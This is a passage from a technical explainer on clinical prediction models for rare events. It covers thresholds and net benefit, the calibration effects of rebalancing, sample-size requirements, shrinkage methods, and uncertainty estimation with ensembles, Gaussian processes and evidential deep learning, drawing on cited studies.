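At a threshold of 0.1, H / B is 1/9, so the clinic accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments (false positives) for each necessary one (true positive). This calculation doesn't depend on the event fraction. If the event becomes rarer, fewer patients reach the threshold, but the threshold should change only if the harms or benefits change.

A developer who rebalances the data can make this choice without anyone noticing. In the balanced version of the running example, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 1%. Keeping the default threshold of 0.5 therefore means accepting up to 99 false positives per true positive, a ratio based on the event fraction rather than a judgement about harm. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues want to keep this judgement out of the model, because patients and health systems differ in how they weigh false positives against false negatives.

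Net benefit uses the same exchange rate to score a model's decisions:

net benefit = TP / N − (t / (1 − t)) × FP / N

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and N is the number of patients. At a threshold of 5%, each false positive cancels 1/19 of a true positive. The calibrated three-group model flags 500 patients with the event and 4,500 without, so its net benefit per 100,000 patients is 500 − 4,500/19 = 263, equivalent to finding 263 events with no unnecessary treatment. The copy with tripled odds flags 800 patients with the event and 19,200 without, so its net benefit is 800 − 19,200/19 = −211. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, so a clinic would do better to treat nobody than to use that copy.

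This approach requires someone to quantify the harms, and its formula assumes that all false positives are equally harmful. It also depends entirely on calibration, which is why its advocates care so much about what worsens calibration.

### Counting events instead of patients

Suppose half of the 1,000 events and 20% of the 99,000 non-events in the running example carry some risk factor. The odds of the event are then four times as high with the factor as without it, an odds ratio of 4. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary between samples of the same size. For the logarithm of an odds ratio (OR), its square is

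Var(log OR) = 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

where a and b are the numbers of events with and without the factor, and c and d are the same for non-events. This gives 1/500 + 1/500 + 1/19,800 + 1/79,200 = 0.0041, and a standard error of 0.064. The events, 1% of the patients, account for 98% of the variance. The table applies the formula to other datasets with the same odds ratio.

| Training data | Event fraction | Standard error | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
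|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 events, 99,000 non-events | 1% | 0.064 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| 1,000 events, 999,000 non-events | 0.1% | 0.063 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| 100 events, 9,900 non-events | 1% | 0.202 | 2.7 to 5.9 |
| 100 events, 100 non-events | 50% | 0.320 | 2.1 to 7.5 |
| Undersampled to 5,000 non-events | 17% | 0.072 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| Undersampled to 1,000 non-events | 50% | 0.101 | 3.3 to 4.9 |
| Events duplicated to 99,000 | 50% | 0.010 (as reported by software) | 3.9 to 4.1 |

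Adding non-events until the imbalance is ten times worse barely changes the standard error, while cutting the events to a tenth triples it. Undersampling to equal numbers does as much damage as losing about 600 of the 1,000 events.

Duplicating the events adds no patients, so the true standard error stays at about 0.064. But ordinary software treats each copy as a new patient and reports 0.010, about a sixth of the true value. Rebalancing therefore creates overconfidence here, in the sense that the reported uncertainty is too low.

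Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that as events become rarer in ever larger datasets, the error in the logistic regression coefficients shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of events, not the number of patients. Undersampling loses no precision in the limit if the analyst keeps many more non-events than events, but it can lose some if the numbers are similar. Oversampling can also lose precision, and it takes more computing.

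King and Zeng recommended undersampling for a different reason, to save money. They studied 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of which involved a war, and argued that researchers could skip collecting nearly 300,000 of the peaceful ones and spend the savings on better measurements. They advised collecting all the events and seldom more than two to five times as many non-events, then correcting the intercept. A hospital already has the records of its non-events, so discarding them saves only computing time.

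### Why few events make predictions too extreme

Suppose a model includes whether a patient was born in an even-numbered month, which has no effect on the outcome. Among 20 patients with the event, 13 could easily have been born in such a month, and the model would estimate an odds ratio of about 1.9. The same degree of luck among 1,000 events would give about 521 such births and an odds ratio of 1.09. A model with many predictors and few events fits many chance associations as large as the first. They spread the predictions out without separating patients by their real risk, so the calibration slope in new patients is below 1.

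A formula that Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, describe gives the expected slope:

S = (χ² − p) / χ²

Here p is the number of coefficients apart from the intercept, and χ² measures how much they improve the fit to the training data. Even a useless coefficient adds about 1 to χ² by chance. If 20 coefficients produce a χ² of 200, about 20 of that is due to chance, and the expected slope is 180/200, or 0.9. With a tenth of the data, the real part of χ² falls from 180 to 18 but the chance part stays at 20, so the expected slope drops to 18/38, or 0.47.

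Simulations by Puhr and colleagues help separate the effect of the number of events from that of the event fraction. In each setting, they fitted logistic regression with ten predictors to 1,000 simulated datasets. The table is sorted by the expected number of events and gives the average slope for weak predictor effects and for effects twice as large.

| Patients | Event fraction | Expected events | Slope, weak effects | Slope, strong effects |
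|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 25 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The slope rises with the number of events. At an event fraction of 5%, it is 0.43 with 25 events and 0.86 with 150. The datasets with 25 and 30 events have similar slopes, although the event fraction is five times as high in one as in the other. This is good evidence that the problem is too few events and not imbalance, at least where the model has the right form, as it did in these simulations.

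The extreme case is separation, in which some combination of predictors divides the events from the non-events perfectly. Larger coefficients then always improve the fit, so the estimates grow without limit and the predicted risks approach 0 and 1. If outcomes were coin tosses, a model with 24 predictors could perfectly separate 50 patients about half the time. Undersampling can cause separation. When Van den Goorbergh and colleagues reduced simulated datasets of 2,500 patients to about 25 events and 25 non-events, standard logistic regression with 24 predictors failed to converge.

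Neural networks have far more coefficients, and a large one can separate almost any training set. Once it labels every training patient correctly, it can still lower the loss by making its predictions more extreme. Raising the predicted risk of a patient with the event from 90% to 99% cuts that patient's loss from 0.105 to 0.010. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that the image classifiers of the time were much more overconfident than the small networks of the 1990s. Late in training, the error rate on new images kept falling while the cross-entropy got worse. Dividing the log-odds by one number, chosen on separate data, removed most of the miscalibration. Some of their main experiments used 100 equally common image classes, so extreme predictions don't require imbalance.

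Large networks don't always overfit, however. Matthias Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that some newer image models were among the best calibrated, and that neither their size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained why. The number of events per coefficient is therefore a poor guide to how a network will behave, though it works fairly well for logistic regression.

### King and Zeng's small-sample bias

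King and Zeng seem to contradict the claim that imbalance is harmless. They warn that logistic regression "can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events". Yet their own formula depends mainly on the number of events. For a model with one predictor whose coefficient is already known, the average error in the intercept is roughly

(π − 0.5) / (n × π × (1 − π))

where n is the number of patients and π the event fraction. Since n × π is the number of events, the bias for a rare event is close to −0.5 divided by that number. At an event fraction of 1%, it is −0.025 with 20 events and −0.0005 with 1,000. The first lowers a risk of 1% to about 0.976%, and the second to 0.9995%.

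Random error matters much more than this bias. With 20 events, the standard error of the intercept in this simple model is about 0.22, nine times the bias. When the model also has to estimate the other coefficient, King and Zeng found that the error in that coefficient usually goes in the opposite direction from the error in the intercept. They attribute this partly to the condition that predicted events equal observed events, which keeps the total right even when the risks for particular patients are wrong.

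King and Zeng also write that no sample is large enough if the events are sufficiently rare. In their example, which has 20,000 observations and an event fraction of 0.15%, their preferred method and ordinary logistic regression differ by up to 1.8 percentage points in estimated risk. But that sample has only 30 events, and the 1.8 points are a difference between two methods, not a measured error in either.

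King and Zeng's preferred method averages each patient's risk over the uncertainty in the coefficients, which raises low risks. In their simulations, which used one predictor, it gave smaller errors than ordinary logistic regression. Puhr and colleagues tested it with ten predictors and found that it performed worst in almost every setting and overestimated the average risk by up to 38.8%. They suspect that its merits depend strongly on the setting. A developer with few events can't assume that correcting for underestimated risk will improve the predictions.

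### Firth's correction and shrinkage

Firth's correction is a standard remedy for separation. It works as if the analyst had added a few artificial patients, half of them with the event. Puhr and colleagues give an example with 100 patients without a risk factor, five of whom have the event, and five patients with the factor, one of whom has it. Ordinary logistic regression predicts risks of 5% and 20%. Firth's correction adds half a patient to each of the four cells and predicts 5.4% and 25%. If none of the five patients with the factor had the event, ordinary logistic regression would give such patients a risk of zero, which is far too confident given only five people, whereas Firth's correction would give them 8.3%.

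The artificial patients also raise the average risk when events are rare. With k events, N patients and p predictors, the average becomes roughly

(k + (p + 1)/2) / (N + p + 1)

With ten predictors and an event fraction of 1%, Firth's correction makes the average predicted risk about 27% too high for 20 events and 0.5% too high for 1,000. The distortion is therefore largest in small datasets, where the correction is most needed. Puhr and colleagues propose two fixes. FLIC keeps Firth's coefficients but re-estimates the intercept so that the predicted number of events matches the observed number. FLAC refits the model with an extra variable that marks the artificial patients added by the correction.

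Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to the loss, usually leaving the intercept unpenalised. It pulls predictions towards their average without changing their total. The next table compares the methods in Puhr and colleagues' simulations with 3,000 patients, about 30 events and weak effects. The typical error is the root mean squared difference between predicted and true risk.

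| Method | Average slope | Standard deviation of slope | Typical error in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Firth | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| FLIC | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| FLAC | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Ridge | 1.35 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

Ridge has the smallest error, but its slope varies so much that a developer can't know whether a particular model's predictions will be too extreme or too cautious. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) explain in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that this happens because the developer has to estimate the amount of shrinkage from the same small dataset. If the model looks excellent by chance, the developer will estimate that it needs little shrinkage when it needs a lot.

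*To tune or not to tune* (2021) also found that the slope varied widely with ridge regression in small or sparse data. It cites an earlier suggestion by Van Calster and colleagues to use FLIC, which shrinks the coefficients only slightly but gives more consistent slopes. *Think before you shrink* (2023) attributes the problem to using one penalty for all coefficients, and reports better accuracy and calibration when the penalty can differ between them. Even so, in an example in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), every shrinkage method raised the chance of an acceptable model, despite making the slope more variable.

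### How many events are enough?

An old rule asks for ten events per coefficient. Riley, Ensor and colleagues consider this too simple and propose four calculations, of which the developer takes the largest answer. The calculation that limits overfitting is

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R² / S))

where S is the target slope, usually 0.9, and R² is the Cox-Snell measure of how much the predictors improve the fit. With an event fraction of 1%, this R² can't exceed 0.11 even for a perfect model. The three-group model in the running example has an R² of about 0.022. For a model of that strength with 20 coefficients, the four calculations give these answers:

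| Requirement | Patients | Events at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk correct to within 5 percentage points | 16 | fewer than 1 |
| Average error in individual risks of 5 points or less | 174 | about 2 |
| Overstatement of fit (Nagelkerke R²) of 0.05 or less | 3,700 | 37 |
| Expected calibration slope of 0.9 | 8,100 | 81 |

The first two requirements are too lenient for a rare event, because an error of 5 percentage points is five times the average risk. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that the permitted error should depend on the event fraction, and in their tests they use a tenth of that fraction. With that target, the second formula would require about 230,000 patients and 2,300 events, although they tested it only at event fractions between 10% and 50%. A developer could therefore need 81 events for a good slope, or 2,300 for accurate individual risks.

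The number of events needed also depends on how well the model discriminates. For 12 predictors and an event fraction of 10%, the slope formula gives 34 events per predictor if the AUROC is 0.65 and about 5 if it is 0.85. The second figure is too low, as Pavlou and colleagues found in simulations that such a model needs 8. In another example, with 24 predictors, an event fraction of 17.4% and an AUROC of 0.89, the formula gave a sample size of 620 patients. Models developed on that many patients had an average slope of 0.80 instead of the target of 0.90, which took 1,310 patients to reach.

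Even when the average slope is 0.9, individual models can have much lower slopes. In Pavlou and colleagues' main simulations, about 12% of models had a slope below 0.8 even with the correct sample size. The share was 21% with four predictors and 8% with 22, because the formula gives a smaller sample size for models with fewer predictors. In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer a stricter criterion, under which a model must reach its target with a probability of, say, 80%. Their software finds the necessary size by simulating many training sets, and it works for machine-learning models as well as regression.

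Many developers do none of this. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites a review in which 67% of studies had a high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

### Do flexible models have the same guarantee?

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues studied only logistic regression and say that random forests and neural networks still need testing. A critic could object that logistic regression is special in that the number of events it predicts equals the number observed, and that imbalance may well distort models that lack this property.

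Some flexible models share this property. The last layer of a neural network usually has its own intercept. If the developer trains the network to a minimum with plain cross-entropy and doesn't penalise that intercept, the predicted risks add up to the number of events. Early stopping or focal loss can break this equality. A random forest averages trees grown on different resampled sets of patients, so its total need not match exactly.

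For flexible models, however, the guarantee is less useful even where it holds. A network that has memorised its training data predicts 100% for every event and 0% for every non-event in that data. Its predicted risks therefore add up to exactly the number of events, but its predictions for new patients may still be very poor.

The better reply to the critic, which doesn't rely on the equality, is that cross-entropy is a proper loss at any event fraction, so a flexible model with enough data should approach the true risks. Resampling changes the probability that the model is trained to estimate, whatever the type of model. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument formally, and studies by several groups, including *Tipping the Balance*, have since tested it on non-linear models. Van Smeden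 and Van Calster also co-authored the Piccininni paper, so it is not an independent endorsement of their view.

The amount of data needed may still be large. Shamsutdinova and colleagues warn that models whose coefficients change a lot with small changes in the data, such as deep networks, need larger samples to perform well reliably. There is no simple formula for how many events a hospital's network requires. The variance formula also leaves out the difficulty of collecting rare events. At an event fraction of 1%, each additional event requires the records of another 100 patients.

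The mathematical argument for this view applies to models trained to convergence, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from weighting in networks that stop training early. Comparing such a network's total predicted risk with the number of events in separate data would show whether its average prediction is wrong, and re-estimating the intercept, as FLIC does, would correct that error. Neither step would improve how well the network ranks patients.

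## The case for attaching uncertainty to each patient's prediction

Re-estimating an intercept shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't show which predictions are based on plenty of data and which on almost none. In the running example, the intervals of 9% to 11% and 4% to 21% around a 10% risk could belong to two patients scored by the same model, respectively one with a common medical history and one with an unusual combination of diagnoses. If the model reports only a single risk, both patients get 10%. Advocates of uncertainty estimates think this omission matters most for rare outcomes, where many predictions are based on few events.

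### Two hundred networks and one patient

In an early intensive care study, *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 copies of a neural network to predict death in hospital, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The copies performed almost identically on the usual measures. AUROC on the test patients averaged 0.862 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and the average gap between predicted risk and event frequency was 1.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Yet for some patients the 200 predicted risks spanned as much as 57.5 percentage points.

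Dusenberry and colleagues also compared the networks' decisions, setting each network's decision threshold to give a sensitivity of 70%. Nearly all the networks led to the same decision for some patients, but the decisions differed much more for others. Networks that did better for men tended to do worse for women (a correlation of −0.44), so the choice of seed can favour one group over another without changing the overall score.

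Averaging the 200 predictions raised AUROC only from 0.862 to 0.864. The main reason to train many networks is therefore to measure the spread of their predictions, but the value of doing so is easy to overstate. The expected benefit of treatment minus its harm rises linearly with risk, so averaging it over all the plausible risks gives the same result as using the average risk. At a threshold of 5%, a clinic should treat both of the patients above, however wide the second interval is. The interval matters when the clinic has a third option, such as another test or a specialist's opinion, or when developers decide which patients they need more data on.

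### Random weights and repeated training

An ordinary network has one value for each weight. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution for each, usually a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Training minimises

average cross-entropy over random draws of the weights + KL(weight distributions ‖ prior)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distributions have moved from a prior set by the developer. It keeps them wide unless the data support narrower ones. To make a prediction, the software draws a full set of weights, calculates the patient's risk and repeats the process. The mean of these risks is the prediction, and their standard deviation is a measure of model uncertainty.

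Suppose a diagnosis adds 1.5 to a patient's log-odds and brings the risk to 10%. If the diagnosis is common, the standard deviation of its weight might be 0.1, and 95% of the draws would give risks between 8% and 12%. If it is rare, the standard deviation might be 0.8, and the range would be 2% to 35%. The average risk across the draws would also be higher for the rare diagnosis, about 12%, because an increase in log-odds changes a low risk more than an equal decrease does. King and Zeng's preferred method raises low risks for the same reason.

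An ensemble requires training the whole network several times to get a spread of predictions. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it trains only one network. It repeats each patient's prediction with a different random selection of the network's units switched off, then measures how much the answers vary. Loftus and colleagues found that it was the most common method in their review. However, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025) points out that the spread depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

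These spreads differ in what they measure. Riley and colleagues resampled the patients, so their intervals estimate how much a predicted risk would change with a different sample. The 200 networks all had the same training patients, so their spread leaves out that variation. An ensemble also cannot detect an error that all its members share. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) describes earlier work that splits model uncertainty into variance and bias, and criticises popular methods for missing the bias.

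Dusenberry and colleagues also tested which parts of a network to make random. On their main database, the best choice was the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each diagnosis, drug or word. The model with random embeddings had 7.22 million parameters, while each member of the ensemble had 6.16 million. Its AUROC was 0.861, compared with 0.864 for the ensemble, and the spread of predictions for individual patients looked similar. Making every weight random lowered AUROC to 0.855, although that version did better than the others on several measures in a second database.

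### Gaussian processes and inducing points

A Gaussian process estimates a patient's log-odds by comparing the patient with others. A function called a kernel, k, gives each pair of patients a similarity, which shrinks as their records differ more. Predictions near many known patients are precise, and predictions far from all of them return to the prior, with its full width. With a numerical outcome and a single known patient x, the variance for a new patient x* is

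variance = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, x)² / (k(x, x) + σ²)

where σ² is the noise in the outcome. Suppose that the prior variance is 1, the noise is 0.1 and similarity falls off along a bell curve. The variance is then 0.09 for a new patient identical to the known one, 0.67 for a patient one standard width of the curve away, and almost exactly 1 at three widths. For a yes-or-no outcome, the method passes the estimate through the logistic function to get a risk, and the calculation becomes approximate.

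This behaviour is attractive for rare events, but the method has to compare every pair of patients. For the heart failure training set of Li and colleagues, which has about 552,000 patients, the table of similarities would have about 300 billion entries, and computing time grows with the cube of the number of patients. Sparse Gaussian processes replace the patients with a small number of inducing points, which are artificial reference patients whose positions the model learns. Li and colleagues used 40. A variant called KISS-GP puts the points on a regular grid, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of patients. The drawback is that 40 points have to summarise all the patients, including those with the event.

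Raw health records are also hard to compare. In deep kernel learning, a neural network turns each record into a short list of features, 24 numbers in this study, and the Gaussian process compares those. But if the network gives an unusual patient nearly the same features as many ordinary patients, the Gaussian process will treat them as close neighbours and produce a narrow spread. Li and colleagues combined the two approaches to deal with this. They made the features random, so that each draw gives the patient slightly different values, and applied a KISS-GP to them. The final spread then reflects uncertainty in the features as well as in the comparison.

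### Six models of heart failure, diabetes and depression

Li and colleagues tested the combined model on their three six-month prediction tasks, using diagnoses, medications and ages from primary-care records linked to hospital data. The datasets contained 788,880 patients for heart failure (8.3% with the event), 913,799 for diabetes (11.3%) and 1,453,012 for depression (16%). To be included, patients needed at least three years of records and ten different diagnosis codes.

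All six models used the same network, BEHRT, which treats a medical history somewhat like a text whose words are diagnoses and drugs. Li and colleagues pretrained BEHRT on unlabelled records, then trained each model on 70% of the patients and tested it on the other 30%. They drew 30 predictions per patient, and drawing 60 made no material difference. The table gives the AUROC of the average prediction.

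| Model | Heart failure | Diabetes | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings | 0.942 | 0.830 | 0.774 |
| Random output layer | 0.933 | 0.825 | 0.765 |
| Random embeddings and output layer | 0.941 | 0.835 | 0.778 |
| Sparse Gaussian process | 0.945 | 0.834 | 0.782 |
| KISS-GP | 0.945 | 0.837 | 0.782 |
| Combined model | 0.941 | 0.834 | 0.776 |

The combined model was slightly worse than plain KISS-GP on all three tasks, so any advantage must be in its uncertainty estimates, which are hard to judge. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which several methods gave spreads that were too narrow but scored about as well as a near-exact reference method on log-likelihood, a standard measure of predictions. They therefore proposed two other criteria: predictions for the rarer class should have more model uncertainty, and wrong predictions should have a wider spread than right ones.

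Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy against confidence, the probability of the predicted label. For each confidence threshold, they measured accuracy only among the patients above it. The combined model was less accurate than the others at low thresholds and more accurate at high ones, which they take as evidence that it makes fewer overconfident mistakes. The comparison is loose because the patients above a given threshold differ from model to model.

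For the first criterion, Li and colleagues treated each draw of the weights as a separate model, plotted its calibration curve, and measured how much the curves varied. The Bayesian networks' curves hardly varied at high predicted risks for heart failure. The combined model's curves varied widely at high predicted risks for all three diseases and were closer to perfect calibration there. Li and colleagues conclude that the combined model's uncertainty reflects the shortage of positive cases.

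### Should a rare event mean a more uncertain prediction?

The first criterion is an intuition, and Li and colleagues present it as one. It has to mean that patients with high predicted risks should have wider spreads than patients with low ones. It can't mean that a patient's risk of the event is more uncertain than the same patient's chance of avoiding it, because with only two outcomes the two add up to 1 and so have the same spread.

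Which group's risk estimate is more uncertain depends on the scale. In the running example, the interval extends about 0.8 percentage points either way for the 10% group and only 0.03 points for the 0.25% group. As a share of the risk, however, that is 8% for the 10% group and 14% for the 0.25% group. The low-risk group is more uncertain on this scale because it has only 200 events, against 500 in the 10% group.

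Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, explain part of the effect. If the mean of a patient's draws is μ, their variance can't exceed μ(1 − μ). At a mean risk of 1%, the variance is at most 0.0099, however much the networks disagree about the log-odds. Toure and Stephens therefore divide the variance by 2μ, so that rare classes can register as uncertain. Raw spreads will tend to satisfy the first criterion simply because high risks have more room to vary. Dusenberry and colleagues found such a pattern, with less variable predictions on average for patients who survived and a spread that grew with age, as did the death rate.

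The heart failure data also had no obvious shortage of events. An event fraction of 8.3% means about 65,000 patients had the diagnosis, about 46,000 of them in the training set. If the number of events is what limits certainty, a narrow spread may have been correct for many of these patients. Li and colleagues object that the Bayesian networks were very certain despite an average precision of only about 0.63, but modest precision can come from data uncertainty, which model uncertainty should not reflect.

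Variation between calibration curves is only an indirect measure of the uncertainty in individual predictions. The 200 networks in the intensive-care study had nearly the same calibration error but gave very different predictions for some patients, so similar curves don't show that individual predictions are stable. Curves can also vary because an event frequency based on few patients changes more from draw to draw, and the combined model made few predictions above 0.8 for depression.

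### Wrong predictions and wide spreads

For the second criterion, Li and colleagues labelled patients as positive or negative using a predicted risk of 0.5 as the cutoff, then compared the spreads of right and wrong labels. The models with a Gaussian process but no random embeddings failed because their spreads were either similar for right and wrong labels or wider for right ones. For three models that showed the expected pattern of wider spreads for wrong labels, Li and colleagues scored how far apart the two sets of spreads were. Higher scores were better.

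| Model | Heart failure, positive | Heart failure, negative | Diabetes, positive | Diabetes, negative | Depression, positive | Depression, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 0.330 | 0.867 | 0.105 | 0.146 | 0.009 | 0.279 |
| Random embeddings | 0.298 | 0.995 | 0.585 | 0.286 | 0.009 | 0.250 |
| Random embeddings and output layer | 0.360 | 0.224 | 0.427 | 0.311 | 0.009 | 0.158 |

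The combined model scores best in one of six columns and ties for best in another. For diabetes it is clearly the worst. Li and colleagues describe it as about equal to the Bayesian networks for heart failure and slightly behind them for diabetes. They prefer it overall because it is the only model that satisfies both criteria, so their preference depends on how sound the first criterion is.

The second criterion has a problem of its own. The standard deviation of a predicted risk is roughly

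p × (1 − p) × standard deviation of the log-odds

If the log-odds of every patient were equally uncertain, the spread in predicted risk would still be 24 times as wide at a risk of 40% as at 1%. A calibrated model that labels patients at both risks "no event" will be wrong for 40% of the first group and 1% of the second. Wrong labels would therefore have wider spreads on average than correct ones, even though the spread contained no information beyond the predicted risk.

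Comparing patients with the same predicted risk removes this effect, but a good model should then show no difference in event rates between patients with narrow and wide spreads. Hoarau proves this for models whose uncertainty meets a condition he calls epistemic calibration. If a group with narrow spreads and a group with wide spreads both have a mean risk of 10%, and both means are right, 10% of each group will have the event. If 15% of the wide group have it, the model should have given them a risk of 15%. A wide spread therefore indicates that the 10% might change with more data, but not that the patient is a probable false negative, which is what Li and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to find.

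Hoarau's condition requires only that, among patients given the same distribution of risks, the event frequency equals the mean of that distribution. It therefore can't show whether a spread has the right width, either. A model that met the condition would still meet it if a developer doubled every spread, or shrank them all to zero, without moving the means. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for uncertainty and plan tests on simpler problems where it is available.

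### A cohort that no clinic sees

Li and colleagues report that the combined model also overestimated risk for all three diseases in the test patients. They call this a common challenge with imbalanced data but don't identify the cause. Averaging over uncertain log-odds may have contributed, since it raises low predicted risks.

The way Li and colleagues selected patient records adds a second error, which doesn't appear in those calibration curves. They used the entire record up to the first diagnosis for people who developed the disease. For everyone else, they cut the record at a random point with more than six months of data after it. The 8.3% is therefore far above the true six-month incidence. If the true incidence were 0.5%, the intercept correction from the previous section would turn a predicted risk of 50% into about 5%. The test set was built the same way as the training set, so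 a model could look perfectly calibrated on it and still be badly wrong in a doctor's surgery. All 30 draws would share the error, so the interval could be narrow despite it.

Even that correction assumes that the records differ only in how many belong to each class. Records that stop just before a diagnosis probably contain the visits and prescriptions leading up to it. Li and colleagues list the inputs whose embeddings had the least uncertainty. For diabetes, these include diabetes drugs, urine glucose test strips and a code for unspecified diabetes. For depression, antidepressants come first. Two clinicians confirmed that most of the listed inputs were closely related to the disease, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model can help to find risk factors. But the lists may also reflect that some patients were already being treated before their recorded "first" diagnosis, which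 would make the prediction task easier than it looks.

### Sending uncertain patients to a doctor

One natural use for uncertainty is to let the model handle the clear cases and refer the rest to a doctor. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) tried this with 21,139 intensive-care stays, of which 13.2% ended in death. They used ensembles of five neural networks, ensembles of five logistic regressions fitted to resampled patients, and Monte Carlo dropout. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest at a predicted risk of 50%.

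Removing the most uncertain patients lowered AUROC among the remaining ones, but raised it when the model was trained with class weights. The weights made the predicted risks too high, but recalibration on separate data brought the calibration error back to about 0.02. These results do not necessarily show that imbalance ruins uncertainty estimates or that rebalancing repairs them.

The running example suggests a simpler explanation. The three-group model is perfectly calibrated, and the patients nearest to 50% are the 5,000 with a risk of 10%. Referring them to a doctor removes half of all events, and AUROC among the rest drops from 0.83 to 0.72. Nothing is wrong with the model or the referrals, since these are the patients a doctor should see first. Balanced training would change the three predicted risks to about 92%, 67% and 20% without changing the ranking. The middle group would then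 be nearest to 50% and count as the most uncertain, and referring it instead would leave AUROC at 0.83.

The same arithmetic applies to the results of Lechuga López and colleagues, who also refer patients by entropy. Their main model had an average AUROC of 0.739 on all patients and 0.705 across the range of referral thresholds. Giving more weight to rare conditions raised the AUROC across thresholds to 0.764, but the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant, and the overall calibration error grew from 2.1% to 4.9%. They attribute the main model's decline under referral to poor calibration for the rarer class, but some of the decline would occur even with perfect calibration.

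The entropy of an averaged prediction combines data uncertainty with model uncertainty, and Meijerink and colleagues argue that how much each should count depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a firm label should set aside patients with either kind of uncertainty. When the goal is to estimate risk, a prediction of 50% is acceptable if enough data support it, and only predictions based on little data are a concern.

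Meijerink and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty rises for unfamiliar patients. They left a group out of the training data, such as one sex, an ethnic group or patients with a particular disease, and compared its uncertainty with that of ordinary test patients. The ensembles and dropout mostly gave the missing group about the same uncertainty as everybody else. Emergency admissions were an exception, and the model also predicted poorly for them. When the researchers corrupted the data by multiplying one measurement by 10 or 1,000, the ensembles became more certain on average. A separate network that learns to compress and rebuild patient records was better at spotting most of these groups and the corrupted values, although it did no better with new diseases. But a patient with an unusual record isn't necessarily hard to predict, since the most severely ill patients have unusual records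 and their risk is obvious.

### Evidential learning, and a version for rare classes

Evidential deep learning promises an uncertainty estimate from a single network and a single calculation. The network gives each outcome an amount of evidence, e, which can't be negative. For two outcomes,

α₁ = 1 + e₁ (event), α₀ = 1 + e₀ (non-event)

predicted risk = α₁ / (α₁ + α₀)

The two α values define a Beta distribution over possible risks (a Dirichlet distribution when there are more than two outcomes). Evidence of 1 for the event and 17 against it gives a risk of 10% with a 95% range of about 1% to 26%. Evidence of 99 and 899 also gives 10%, but with a range of about 8% to 12%. Training minimises the average cross-entropy over this distribution plus λ times the distribution's distance from a flat one, where the developer sets λ.

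In *Uncertainty-aware Health Diagnostics via Class-balanced Evidential Deep Learning*, Xia, Dang and colleagues argue that imbalance harms this method in two ways. The common classes dominate the average loss, as in any network. The 1s in the formula also make all classes equally likely by default, so a patient with no evidence either way gets a risk of 50%. In a test on ordinary photographs with balanced classes, their network assigned more uncertainty to its mistakes than to its correct answers. After they made the classes unequal, it often assigned very little uncertainty to its mistakes on the rare classes.

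Their first remedy is to average the loss within each class and then across classes, which amounts to weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency. The second is to replace the 1s with a prior that the network learns, with a penalty that pulls it towards the inverse of the class proportions. They tested the method on lung sounds (four classes, the rarest 7.3%), skin images (seven classes, the rarest 1.1%) and single electrocardiogram heartbeats (five classes, the rarest 0.5%). In the table, recall is the share of each class's examples labelled correctly, averaged over classes, and the last column shows how well uncertainty separates wrong labels from right ones.

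| Data and method | Recall | Calibration error | AUROC for finding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung sounds: plain evidential | 0.268 | 0.304 | 0.603 |
| Lung sounds: ensemble with oversampling | 0.431 | 0.286 | 0.628 |
| Lung sounds: class-balanced evidential | 0.422 | 0.163 | 0.640 |
| Skin images: plain evidential | 0.601 | 0.214 | 0.747 |
| Skin images: ensemble with oversampling | 0.739 | 0.102 | 0.840 |
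| Skin images: class-balanced evidential | 0.763 | 0.095 | 0.854 |
| Heartbeats: plain evidential | 0.388 | 0.175 | 0.843 |
| Heartbeats: ensemble with oversampling | 0.728 | 0.068 | 0.598 |
| Heartbeats: class-balanced evidential | 0.778 | 0.062 | 0.911 |

The class-balanced version has the lowest calibration error and is best at detecting mistakes in all three datasets, with a large drop in calibration error for lung sounds. The heartbeat results are the most striking but also the most fragile. The test set has 500 heartbeats, so the rarest class contains only two or three, and labelling one more of them correctly would raise recall by 7 to 10 percentage points, which is more than the method's 4.6-point lead over its closest competitor.

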